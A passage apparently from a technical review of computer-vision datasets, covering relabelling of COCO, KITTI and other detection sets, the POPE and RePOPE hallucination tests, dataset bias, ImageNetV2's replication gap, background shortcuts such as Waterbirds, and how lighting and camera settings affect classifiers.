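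2. Two annotators in turn drew or corrected a tight box around the object at each point.
3. At least 11 annotators chose a class for the object in each box or answered "can't solve".

Each object's soft label consists of the share of votes each class received. Ambiguous objects got further rounds of votes, and experts removed duplicate boxes. To compare these labels with the old ones, Penquitt and colleagues kept only the objects for which one class had more than half the votes. In the Cityscapes training images, annotators only added objects to the existing labels.

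| Dataset | Objects in old labels | Objects in new labels | Change | Missed by old labels | Missed by new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The last two columns come from experts who searched 500 or 600 pictures per dataset for unlabeled objects. For COCO, their figures don't fit the 40 percent increase. If the old labels missed 13.1 percent of objects and the new ones 6.1 percent, the new set should be only about 8 percent larger, since 93.9/86.9 is 1.08. The experts evidently counted objects differently, perhaps by treating everything inside a crowd region as labeled.

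Much of COCO's increase is in objects that often appear in groups, such as carrots, which rose from 371 to 2,039, and books, which rose from 1,161 to 3,218. Penquitt and colleagues attribute a substantial share of the missing objects to the crowd rule, since they labelled each object inside a crowd region separately. Some classes shrank, including televisions, which fell from 288 to 172. COCO has no explicit labelling policy, so they had to write their own after studying the existing labels, and some of the changes reflect a different idea of what belongs in a class.

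They counted an object as missing if no old box overlapped it with an intersection over union above 0.1. By this definition, COCO's old labels miss 16,219 objects. A stricter definition counts only objects at least 40 pixels high with at least 80 percent of the votes, which reduces the number to 2,685, or 7.3 percent of the objects in the old labels. Most of the drop comes from the height requirement, which alone reduces the number to 3,182, while the vote requirement alone reduces it to 11,855. So most of the missing objects are small, but annotators usually agreed about what they were.

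Which figure matters depends on the use. Someone searching a photo collection for carrots needs the system to find only one carrot per picture, while the developer of a driving system may care a great deal about detecting a pedestrian 30 pixels high.

Boxes in the wrong place were the second most common error on COCO, with 7,736 cases, or 3,497 under the stricter definition. Wrong class labels were rare, with 254 cases, or 98 under the stricter definition.

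The new labels miss some objects too. On COCO, 3,057 of the old boxes had no match among the new ones, and a manual review accepted 2,037 of those as marking objects that belong in the dataset.

### How much of KITTI's gap is deliberate

KITTI's 60 percent increase mostly reflects its labelling conventions rather than careless annotation. Of the 22,710 objects missing from the old labels, 71 percent are in "don't care" regions, where annotators left objects unlabelled on purpose, and 6,650 are outside them. Under the stricter definition, only 397 missing objects are outside these regions, equal to about 1 percent of the objects in the old labels.

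KITTI's labels therefore omit much of what is in the street, though they mostly capture what its makers set out to label. Training a detector on them without excluding the "don't care" regions would teach it that thousands of real cars and pedestrians are background.

### The effect of suggesting a class

In the third stage, annotators first saw a suggested class, the one someone had been looking for when they placed the point. As with ReImageNet, such suggestions may sway annotators, and Penquitt and colleagues measured how much. They collected a second set of votes on 1,000 objects from each dataset, and from each of COCO's broad groups of classes. This time they mixed objects of all classes and didn't suggest a class. Annotators took about twice as long per answer.

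On COCO's kitchen objects, the suggested class got an average of 90 percent of the votes when annotators saw the suggestion and 73 percent when they didn't. The difference was 7 points on Pascal VOC and 6 on Cityscapes. KITTI showed no such bias, and the suggested class got a slightly smaller share of the votes with the suggestion than without it. Annotators apparently accept suggestions when they are unsure, which is more likely when they have to tell a cup from a bowl than a car from a pedestrian.

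A statistical correction lowered the kitchen figure to 81 percent, which removed more than half of the bias but not all of it. Some kitchen objects probably still pass the 80 percent threshold only because of the suggestion.

### Stable rankings, except on KITTI

Penquitt and colleagues tested whether the gaps affect comparisons between detectors by scoring six of them on the old and new labels, counting only objects with at least 80 percent of the votes. They measured *average precision*. A detector gives each detection a confidence, and raising the confidence threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall. Average precision averages the precision over all levels of recall, then over classes and over several thresholds for how closely boxes must match.

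Three of the detectors are *open-vocabulary*, which means they take class names as text and can look for those classes without training on that dataset's labels. The other three trained on each dataset's old labels.

| Detector | Type | COCO, old | COCO, new | KITTI, old | KITTI, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | Open-vocabulary | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| YOLO-World | Open-vocabulary | 44.5 | 43.8 | 19.9 | 24.4 |
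| OWL-ViT | Open-vocabulary | 28.7 | 28.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| RT-DETR | Trained on old labels | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8 | Trained on old labels | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Trained on old labels | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |

On COCO, most scores fell by several points, but the ranking hardly changed. Grounding DINO stayed first and OWL-ViT last, while two pairs of closely ranked models swapped places. On Pascal VOC, one such pair swapped. On Cityscapes, Grounding DINO rose from fourth to second.

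On KITTI, the three trained detectors lost more than half their scores, and Grounding DINO went from fourth to first. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that the trained detectors overfitted to the old labels. The drop would fit with detectors having learned to treat unmarked objects as background, but missing objects probably don't explain all of it. RT-DETR's score on large objects alone fell from 80.2 to 44.4, although the old labels for KITTI's validation pictures miss only 188 objects that are at least 40 pixels high and meet the 80 percent threshold. Grounding DINO's score on large objects rose from 36.2 to 67.5. The two sets of labels probably also differ in where annotators drew the boxes and which class they chose, and the trained detectors had learned KITTI's conventions for both.

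### From COCO's labels to a test for language models

Multimodal language models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, a test for this made up of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" Its most common version uses 500 COCO pictures, each with at least three labelled objects. Each picture has three questions about classes labelled in it, where the correct answer is "yes", and three about classes not labelled in it, where the correct answer is "no". The "no" answers are reliable only if COCO's workers found every class in the picture.

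POPE has three sets of "no" questions. The random set draws from all the classes not labelled in the picture, the popular set uses the most common of these, and the adversarial set uses those that most often appear with the objects in the picture. The adversarial set is meant to catch models that guess from context, but its classes are also the most likely to be in the picture without a label.

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, checked all 500 pictures and agreed on a new answer to each question.

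| POPE's answer | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No, random set | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No, popular set | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No, adversarial set | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |

POPE inherited some gaps in COCO's labels. COCO's workers had missed people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player and a sliver of carrot in some coleslaw. These gaps do much less harm in POPE than in detection, because POPE tests only whether a class is present, so fifteen unlabelled people in an image make no difference if a sixteenth is labelled.

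The wrong "yes" answers were more common. They came from mislabelled objects, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. COCO's makers had accepted a class if any one of eight workers marked it. They relied on later stages to remove mistakes, but some evidently remained.

RePOPE corrects the wrong answers and drops the ambiguous questions. On the random set, these changes nearly doubled the number of false "yes" answers for most of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested. InternVL2.5-26B, for example, went from 60 false "yes" answers to 111, mainly because it had answered "yes" to questions like the one about the scooter.

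The ranking by F1, the equally weighted F-measure, also changed. Averaged over the three sets, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth and Ovis2-4B rose from third to first. InternVL2.5-26B had answered "yes" to 54 percent of POPE's questions and Ovis2-4B to 46 percent, so the wrong "yes" labels had favoured InternVL2.5-26B. The top ten models were also within 1.3 points of one another on POPE, so small corrections could reorder them.

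Researchers still use POPE's original 9,000 questions, as in *ESC* (2026). The choice between POPE's and RePOPE's labels can greatly change a strong system's error count. In *SpecLook* (2026), 234 of the answers a system gave after a single view of the picture were wrong by POPE's labels. By RePOPE's labels, 137 of these are correct and 56 are wrong, and the other 41 are dropped as ambiguous.

### Finding everything that matches a phrase

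*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model from Meta that doesn't use a fixed list of classes. A user gives it a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and it outlines every matching object in the picture.

To make the training labels, one model proposed phrases for a picture and another proposed outlines of the matching objects. Annotators then checked whether each outline was good and whether every matching object had one. In a picture that passed the second check for "apple", anything without an outline should not be an apple. When a picture failed that check, people added, removed or corrected outlines by hand, or drew one "group" outline around small objects that were hard to separate. Carion and colleagues later trained a language model on the annotators' decisions so that it could do both checks, which roughly doubled the speed of the work.

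They also added phrases for things the model was likely to mark even though they were not in the picture. In one experiment, adding 30 such phrases per picture raised the correlation between the model's prediction of whether anything in the picture matched a phrase and the reference answer from 0.44 to 0.68.

Free phrases are harder to label than fixed classes because people interpret the same phrase differently. "Mouse" may mean an animal or a computer device, "large" and "cozy" are matters of opinion, and a "mirror" may or may not include its frame. Definitions can settle such questions for a fixed list of classes, but the training data has 4 million phrases, too many to define.

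Carion and colleagues wrote guidelines to reduce the ambiguity, let annotators reject phrases that were too unclear, and added a component to the model for handling ambiguous phrases. For the main part of their test set, three people labelled each phrase independently. The researchers compare the model's answer with all three sets of labels and keep the best score, so the model can include the mirror's frame or leave it out if at least one annotator did the same.

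On this test SAM 3 scored 54.1, against an estimated 72.8 for people. The score is a measure of how well they judged whether anything in the picture matched the phrase, multiplied by a measure of how well their outlines fit. People got 0.94 out of 1 on the first and 77 out of 100 on the second, so they mostly agreed about whether a match was present but agreed less about what to outline. Some of that disagreement may come from careless tracing rather than different readings of the phrase.

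Keeping the best of three scores is reasonable for "mirror", where both readings are legitimate. It is more lenient for "large", where the model has three chances to match somebody's opinion. It also rewards a model for matching an annotator's mistake.

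## Choosing the photographs and their backgrounds

Before annotators can label a photograph, someone has to take it, post it online, find it and decide to keep it. Each step leaves some pictures out, so much of what a system can learn depends on choices people make before labeling begins.

Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, as the saliency researchers noticed, and to pick a flattering angle in good light. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues describe *capture bias* as the effect of the camera and of the collector's preferences for viewpoint and lighting. In a well-known example from 2011, an image search for mugs returned mostly mugs with the handle on the right. Search engines add another bias because they depend heavily on the text around a picture, and few people mention a chair that is half visible at the edge of a party photo. Annotators then remove the doubtful cases.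 The ImageNet team kept only pictures that a large majority of workers had confirmed, and the saliency datasets left out pictures on which viewers disagreed. Even if nobody makes a mistake, the resulting pictures are tidier than what a robot's camera would record.

### Telling datasets apart by their pictures

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) tested whether the choice of photographs makes a dataset recognisable. They trained a classifier to name which of 12 datasets a picture came from. If all 12 had been fair samples of the visual world, the classifier would have been right about one time in 12, but it did significantly better. Some of this was easy because one dataset contained only cars. They also found that a model trained to recognise an object in one dataset often did poorly on another.

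In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game with much larger datasets that were meant to be varied. Three of them were YFCC (100 million pictures from Flickr), CC (12 million captioned pictures from the web) and DataComp (a billion captioned pictures from an archive of web pages). A network trained on a million pictures from each correctly named the source of new pictures 84.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples without a time limit, averaged 45.4 percent. As a check, Liu and He split YFCC at random into three parts and trained a network to tell the parts apart. This network could memorise a limited number of training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones.

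In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed different kinds of information from the images and trained a new classifier on each version to learn what shows which dataset an image came from.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original picture | 82.0% |
| Only the outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Only a map of which kind of thing is where | 69.8% |
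| Only a one-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| Only the picture's average colour | 48.5% |

YFCC's pictures are darker and show more outdoor scenes with people, as one would expect from a photo-sharing site. DataComp has many digital graphics.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that these classifiers rely largely on the original pictures' dimensions in pixels. Networks need inputs of a fixed size, usually 224 by 224 pixels, and a small picture enlarged to that size has a different fine texture from a large one shrunk to it. DataComp has many pictures about 100 pixels across, and CC has many about 640 pixels across. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave three trained networks meaningless computer-generated textures. The networks attributed 75 to 83 percent of the 1,000 textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels to DataComp, and about half of the textures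 measuring 640 by 640 pixels to CC.

Saleknia and Sabokrou then measured content differently. They used DINOv2, a model trained without labels, to describe each picture, sorted the descriptions into three clusters, and checked how well the clusters matched the three datasets. The match was only 47 percent, so they conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the differences in content.

The textures are good evidence that file size inflates the scores, but the clustering result is much weaker evidence that the content is nearly the same. The three clusters might well separate people, landscapes and products, which all three datasets contain in different proportions. A simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 descriptions, with the dataset names as labels, reached 66.9 percent accuracy. Saleknia and Sabokrou had chosen DINOv2 because it is fairly insensitive to resolution, so much of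 that score probably reflects content. The captions support this, since they seldom mention a picture's size. A classifier can therefore probably name the source from content alone about two times in three.

This game can show that datasets differ, but not which is closest to the world, what all of them lack, or how much the differences matter. To measure how much they matter, Liu and He trained a model without labels on each of six datasets and tested each model on all six. On each dataset, the model trained on it did best, as with the saliency datasets. A model trained on an equal mixture of the six, with no more pictures in total, had the best average.

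### Three ways to rebuild the same test set

Pictures can come from the same website, have correct labels and still produce very different scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* when they built ImageNetV2, the newer test set on which models consistently score lower. They collected candidate pictures uploaded to Flickr around the same time as ImageNet's own. Like the ImageNet team, they asked crowd workers to select the pictures that showed the class. They showed each picture to at least ten workers. A picture's *selection frequency* is the share of workers who select it. They mixed in some of ImageNet's validation pictures, whose selection frequency averaged 71 percent.

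They then chose ten pictures per class under each of three rules, and removed any wrongly labelled pictures by hand.

| Rule | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the selection frequencies of ImageNet's own pictures | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take pictures that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten most often selected pictures | 93% | +2.1 points |

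The scores differ by about 14 points between the first rule and the last. The convolutional networks that Recht and colleagues tested span roughly the same range, excluding AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the field's switch to neural networks, and a few models designed to match it. Testing on only the clearest pictures could therefore raise a developer's score as much as several years of improvements to the networks.

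The drop under the first rule was the surprising one, because that set was meant to be as hard as the original. Recht and colleagues concluded that the most likely cause was small differences in how people had selected the pictures. The results didn't fit another possible explanation, that researchers had tuned their models to the old test pictures over the years. Later models would have gone through more tuning, so they should have lost more accuracy on the new set, but they lost slightly less, and the ranking hardly changed.

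### Why matched pictures didn't match

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would select a picture, and the errors don't cancel out if the two pools of pictures differed before they were matched.

Suppose every picture is either clear or unclear, and that 90 percent of people would select a clear one and 50 percent an unclear one. Suppose also that 80 percent of ImageNet's pictures are clear, because its makers had already filtered them, but only 20 percent of the new candidates are. If 7 of 10 workers selected a picture, Bayes' rule gives it a 66 percent chance of being clear if it came from ImageNet and an 11 percent chance if it came from the new candidates. The new picture is therefore probably harder, even though both have the same measured selection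 frequency.

Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a smoother spread of pictures. Let $s$ be a picture's true selection frequency, and let its distribution be $p_{\text{cand}}$ among the candidates and $p_{\text{orig}}$ in ImageNet. They assume that these are beta distributions, a standard family of curves for proportions, with parameters $(\alpha, \beta)$ for the candidates and $(\alpha+1, \beta)$ for ImageNet. If $n$ workers judge each picture, the matched test set has the distribution

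$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{orig}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{cand}}(s).$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, 71 percent of the result is what the researchers wanted and 29 percent is unfiltered candidates. With 40 workers, the unfiltered share falls to 9 percent, but reaches zero only with infinitely many workers.

To check this, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes, with 40 workers judging each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for ImageNet and 80.7 percent for ImageNetV2, so the new pictures were less clear after all. (Both figures are higher than those of Recht and colleagues, probably because Engstrom and colleagues screened their workers.) After correcting for this difference and the remaining noise, they estimated that only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained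 unexplained. The original votes also support this account, since matching with five workers per picture instead of ten increased the drop from 12 to 14 points.

The classifiers still got the pictures behind the other 8.1 points wrong. The correction means that they would do nearly as well on new pictures as clear as ImageNet's. This is reassuring for comparing test sets, but much less so for classifying pictures from a camera that takes unclear ones. This explanation may overlap with the one based on pictures with several valid labels, since workers probably select a picture less often when the object they are looking for is one of many in it.

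### Waterbirds on water

The same habits of photography and selection link objects to particular backgrounds. People mostly photograph ducks on water and woodpeckers on trees, so a classifier can use the background as a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but isn't what the classifier is meant to recognize.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, with 95 percent of the waterbirds pictured on water and 95 percent of the landbirds on land. If a rule labels each picture by its background alone, "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, its accuracy equals the share of test pictures in which bird and background match.

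| Test pictures | Share with matching background | Accuracy of the background rule |
|---|---|---|
| Validation set drawn from the same dataset | 95% | 95% |
| Each kind of bird equally often on water and on land | 50% | 50% |
| Backgrounds swapped | 5% | 5% |

The developers cannot detect the shortcut from the validation accuracy. They would even discard a classifier that recognised the birds themselves correctly 90 percent of the time, because it would score 5 points lower.

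Combining the two cues doesn't necessarily help. Suppose that a classifier has a shape cue that is right 90 percent of the time and a background cue that is right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors. For a picture whose shape suggests a waterbird but whose background is land, the probability of a landbird is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.68.$$

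Training that minimises the loss therefore teaches the classifier to follow the background whenever background and shape indicate different classes. If the shape cue were right 99 percent of the time, the probability of a landbird would be only 0.16 and the classifier would follow the shape. So a classifier is most likely to learn a background shortcut when the objects are hard to tell apart.

Developers can detect the shortcut if they record each validation picture's background and score the mismatched 5 percent separately, because the background rule gets all of those pictures wrong. If every waterbird in the dataset is on water and every landbird is on land, there are no mismatched pictures, and developers can't detect the shortcut however they divide the validation set.

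### Training a model to ignore the background

Researchers have turned this example into a real test, Waterbirds, by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of places. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) uses training sets in which the background matches the bird in either 95 or 100 percent of pictures, and test pictures in which all four combinations of bird and background appear equally often. The main measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination a model handles worst, which would be zero for a model that relied only on the background.

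Zaazou and Thomas started from CLIP, the design that OpenCLIP follows, and trained only a simple final classifier on top of it. With backgrounds that always matched, its worst-group accuracy was 24.5 percent. They then trained CLIP itself to ignore backgrounds, in two steps:

1. They pasted each cut-out object onto many random backgrounds, ran the pictures through CLIP, and averaged the resulting lists of numbers. The backgrounds largely average out, and what remains mostly describes the object.
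2. They trained CLIP to return that average for the object on any background.

| Method | Worst group, 95% matching | Worst group, 100% matching |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| CLIP trained on the same pasted pictures with ordinary class labels | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| CLIP trained to ignore backgrounds | 92.1% | 91.8% |

The middle row is a useful control. With fully matching backgrounds, simply training on birds with random backgrounds produces about 70 percent of the improvement, and the new method adds the rest. Both kinds of training also use pasted pictures much like those in the test, which makes the test easier than real use.

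CounterAnimal is a harder test because it uses ordinary photographs of animals in common and uncommon settings, such as polar bears on ice and on grass. Zaazou and Thomas trained classifiers to distinguish two pairs of similar-looking birds, using training photographs in which the background always matched the species. Their method improved worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over plain CLIP for both pairs, so the improvement carries over to real photographs.

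The method needs cut-out objects, but as few as 50 came within 3 points of the result with about 5,000, provided that each appeared on enough backgrounds. Cutting out rectangles instead of following the objects' outlines reduced worst-group accuracy from 91.6 to 82.5 percent, presumably because a rectangle includes some of the old background. The retrained model also becomes worse at recognising backgrounds. Zaazou and Thomas accept this loss, but it may be unacceptable to someone who needs the same model to sort beach photographs from forest ones.

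### Actions in the wrong place

Backgrounds may matter even more for recognising what people are doing. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) used videos that placed a person from one clip on the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. They asked models to choose the person's action from five answers: the correct action, the action that goes with the background, and three others picked at random.

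| Model | Chose the person's action | Chose the background's action |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 (trained on captioned pictures) | 25% | 59% |
| Slow-Only (trained to classify videos) | 36% | 55% |
| InternVL3-8B (multimodal language model) | 40% | 49% |
| InternVL3-78B (multimodal language model) | 46% | 48% |

The larger InternVL3 model recognised the person's action more often than the smaller one, but it chose the background's action almost as often. Giving the model more video frames improved both results, probably because movement is more informative than a single pose. SigLIP 2 received only one frame, which partly explains its low score.

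More distinctive backgrounds had a stronger effect on the answers. In a test with all 400 actions as possible answers, CLIP labeled 89 percent of the videos with a weather-forecast background "presenting weather forecast", whatever the person was doing. It labeled none of the videos with a clarinet player's background "playing clarinet", since people play the clarinet in many places.

Instructions reduced the errors somewhat. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to consider only the person, it chose the action that matched the background 4.75 points less often than with a neutral question. A prompt that another model had refined by trial and error lowered the rate by up to 9.85 points. A user can change part of the problem specification without retraining the model, but most of the errors remain.

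### Five-legged dogs and altered backgrounds

A familiar setting can influence a multimodal language model's answer more than what is plainly in the picture. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could count parts of familiar things that had been altered, such as a dog with five legs or a shoe logo with an extra stripe. The models made no errors on the unaltered pictures but were right 17.1 percent of the time on the altered ones, where 75.7 percent of their answers would have been correct for the normal version. With the background removed, accuracy rose to 38.1 percent and the share of "normal" answers fell to 35.1 percent.

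That is a large effect, but the models still failed on most of the questions, so backgrounds don't explain all of the failures. For flags and game boards, Vo and colleagues also redrew the pictures, sometimes so that the background looked substantially different. This may have made the flag or board itself less recognisable, which may account for some of the gain. Vo and colleagues saw similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok 4. Much stronger models have come out since, so the percentages for these 2025 models are not a guide to current ones.

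How a model arrives at its answer also matters. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenCLIP with a *diffusion classifier*, which reuses a model built to generate pictures. The classifier adds noise to a photograph, has the model remove the noise once for each possible class name, and picks the name that gives the smallest error. The table shows accuracy on 20 ImageNet classes.

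| Background | OpenCLIP | Diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5% | 91.4% |
| Regenerated to suit the class name | 99.6% | 97.0% |
| Altered in colour | 92.0% | 76.8% |
| Altered in texture | 90.1% | 72.4% |
| Removed | 97.1% | 81.3% |

The diffusion classifier adds up its error over the whole picture, so a large background can count for more than the object. This explains why it lost 15 to 19 points when the background changed, while OpenCLIP lost 5 to 7. Both models use the same text encoder, so it is unlikely to have caused the difference.

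### When the background is evidence

Both models in that comparison did better when the background suited the object. This supports an objection to much of the work on shortcuts, namely that backgrounds carry real information and a good classifier should use it.

People use the background to identify objects. Experts, for example, identified a taxi with the help of a bridge in the background. The accuracy that models lost on tightly cut-out objects in ReImageNet's crop tests partly reflects how much information the surroundings hold. Zhou and colleagues found the same with video. When they trained Slow-Only on people cut out from their backgrounds, it chose the background's action in only 2 percent of the mismatched videos, down from 23 percent, but its accuracy on ordinary videos fell from 49.9 to 23.5 percent. Networks that received both the full video and the cut-out person were slightly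 more accurate than the original on ordinary videos, at about 52 percent, and followed the background slightly less often.

If the task is to recognise weddings or ski races, the setting is part of what the label means, so it is not a shortcut. If the task is to recognise an object, the system should rely on the background only as far as its link with the object will hold where people use the system. In the waterbird example, the background is more accurate than the 90 percent shape cue as long as more than 90 percent of the pictures in use have matching backgrounds. A phone app that identifies birds for walkers may well meet that condition. A camera fixed beside a lake doesn't, because every picture contains water and the background rule would label every bird a waterbird.

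Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure, since unusual cases sometimes matter most. A driving system needs to recognise a sofa on a motorway, even though sofas are rarely there. Some links in the data exist only because of how people collected it. Zaazou and Thomas mention medical images in which a disease is correlated with a particular scanner, perhaps because one hospital treated most of the patients. The disease itself doesn't cause that link, so it may not hold at another hospital, and a specification for diagnosis should rule out the scanner as evidence.

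Developers can specify which settings the system will encounter and what it should output when object and setting conflict. They can then report accuracy separately for matching and mismatched pictures. This requires extra labelling, but without it nobody can distinguish a classifier that uses the background sensibly from one that relies on the background alone.

### Tests for shortcuts can disagree

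Different tests can give different impressions of how much a model depends on backgrounds. OpenCLIP kept at least 90 percent accuracy with altered backgrounds in tests by Fathi and colleagues. Zaazou and Thomas tested a smaller CLIP model without training it on Waterbirds, and it got only 51.3 percent on its worst group. Both results can be right, since the models differ in size and telling 20 dissimilar classes apart is easier than telling waterbirds from landbirds, but a developer could not predict one result from the other.

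Zhou and colleagues gave the same networks two tests, which allows a more direct comparison. One used the videos with swapped backgrounds. The other, Mimetics, shows people miming actions without the usual scene, such as playing a violin that isn't there. With ordinary training, five networks ranked in broadly the same order on both tests. Zhou and colleagues then added training videos of people pasted onto random backgrounds.

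| Network, after the extra training | Correct on swapped backgrounds | Correct on mimed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Both videos, combined by adding | 24.3% | 9.1% |
| Both videos, combined by stacking | 23.2% | 10.9% |
| Both videos, with adjustable weights | 22.5% | 10.1% |
| Cut-out person only | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Full video only | 14.7% | 10.2% |

The network that did best on swapped backgrounds came last on mimed actions, and second place went to the network that had done worst on swapped backgrounds. The scores for mimed actions are all within two points of one another, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Another likely reason is that the extra training videos were made in much the same way as the swapped-background test. A network that receives the cut-out person as well as the full video can learn to rely on the cut-out whenever a person looks pasted in, which helps on that test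 but not with a mime filmed in a real room.

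## Lighting and camera settings

An object can stay in front of the same background and still give a classifier very different numbers, because pixel values also depend on the light and the camera's settings. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, describe the three settings that control how bright a picture comes out:

- *Exposure time* is how long the sensor collects light. A long exposure gives a brighter picture but blurs anything that moves.
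- *Aperture* is the size of the lens opening. A wide opening lets in more light but keeps less of the scene's depth in focus. Photographers give it as an f-number, and a higher number means a smaller opening.
- *ISO* is the sensor's sensitivity setting. A higher ISO brightens the picture without collecting more light, and may add noise.

Cameras also adjust colour and contrast. Without those adjustments, the value recorded for a point in the scene is roughly

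$$v = \min\!\left(255,\ \operatorname{round}\!\left(k\,\frac{L\,t\,S}{N^2}\right)\right),$$

where $L$ is the brightness of the point, $t$ the exposure time, $S$ the ISO, $N$ the f-number and $k$ a constant for the camera.

Suppose two folds of a white shirt are bright enough to give pixel values of 300 and 400. A camera with a maximum value of 255 records both as 255, so the folds disappear. Halving the brightness afterwards turns both into the same grey, about 128, whereas halving the exposure time would have given 150 and 200. At the dark end, values of 0.1 and 0.4 both round to 0, and multiplying them afterwards cannot separate them.

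Dim light also makes a picture noisier. If a pixel collects $n$ photons on average, the count typically varies by about $\sqrt{n}$, which is 1 percent of 10,000 photons but 10 percent of 100. Brightening the picture later multiplies the noise along with the signal.

Software can make the information that remains in a dark image easier for a model to use. *DarkQA* (2025) tested vision-language models on simulated low-light pictures of indoor scenes. Brightening the pictures with software improved the models' accuracy at the two darkest of five light levels but lowered it at the other three.

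Photographers and annotators mostly keep clear pictures, so people who train a system on a typical collection are assuming that its users will get well-exposed pictures too. This is reasonable for a phone app whose users can retake a bad picture. But nobody retakes the pictures from a security camera at night, and a nurse in a dim clinic may not be able to improve the light.

### Training under one kind of light

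Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Gap in Data Augmentation*, measured the effect of training on pictures that all share the same light. They photographed ten toy dogs under 15 lighting settings (three colours of light at five strengths) and made a second set of about the same size using only one of those settings. They trained scaled-down versions of six standard networks on each set, then tested them on pictures of the same toys under continuously changing light.

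| Training pictures | Accuracy of the six networks |
|---|---|
| 15 lighting settings | 98.1–99.7% |
| One lighting setting | 26.4–38.2% |
| One setting, recoloured to imitate all 15 | 82.5–94.4% |
| One setting, with colour changes found by automated search | 82.1–95.1% |

For the third row, Xiao and colleagues photographed a grey card under each setting and used the ratios between its red, green and blue values to recolour the toy pictures. Editing recovered most, but not all, of the loss. Multiplying every pixel by the same factors can't reproduce details that were too bright or too dark to record, or the way real lamps change shadows and reflections. The last row is too favourable because the search chose the colour changes that scored best on the test set.

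The drop probably won't be the same size in larger models. Training small networks on only ten toys under one lamp does little to make them learn anything except how the toys' colours look under that lamp.

### Photographing ImageNet again

Baek and colleagues built ImageNet-ES to test models trained on ordinary photographs. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one repeatedly, with two ceiling lamps on or off. For the half of the pictures that form the test set, they used all 27 manual combinations of three exposure times, three apertures and three ISO values, and took five shots with *auto exposure*, in which the camera chooses the settings itself. By the formula above, the brightest manual combination gives an image about 164,000 times as bright as the darkest, before any clipping.

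| Model | Original pictures | Auto exposure | Average of all manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP, large version | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2, largest version | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

With a well-chosen camera setting, EfficientNet-B0 beat a version of OpenCLIP about 120 times its size that used auto exposure. Baek and colleagues picked the best setting using the test labels, so the last column is an upper limit. They noticed that some of the pictures that worked best for the models looked too bright to people, and concluded that camera control should suit the model rather than the human eye.

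Part of this may have a simpler explanation, which is that the camera's auto exposure handled a glowing screen in a dark room badly. In the table, ResNet-50 did much worse with auto exposure than with the average manual setting, even though many of the manual settings are extremely dark or bright. Auto exposure is only an estimate of what people would like, so its failure is weak evidence that people and models need different pictures.

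Digital edits were a poor substitute for real changes in lighting. Baek and colleagues found that training ResNet-50 with aggressive edits raised its accuracy on digitally damaged pictures from 51.7 to 57.4 percent but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4 to 49.1 percent. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods that adapt CLIP to each test picture. On ImageNet-ES's auto-exposure shots, all seven did worse, by 0.3 to 8.1 points, when copies with altered brightness, saturation and hue were added.

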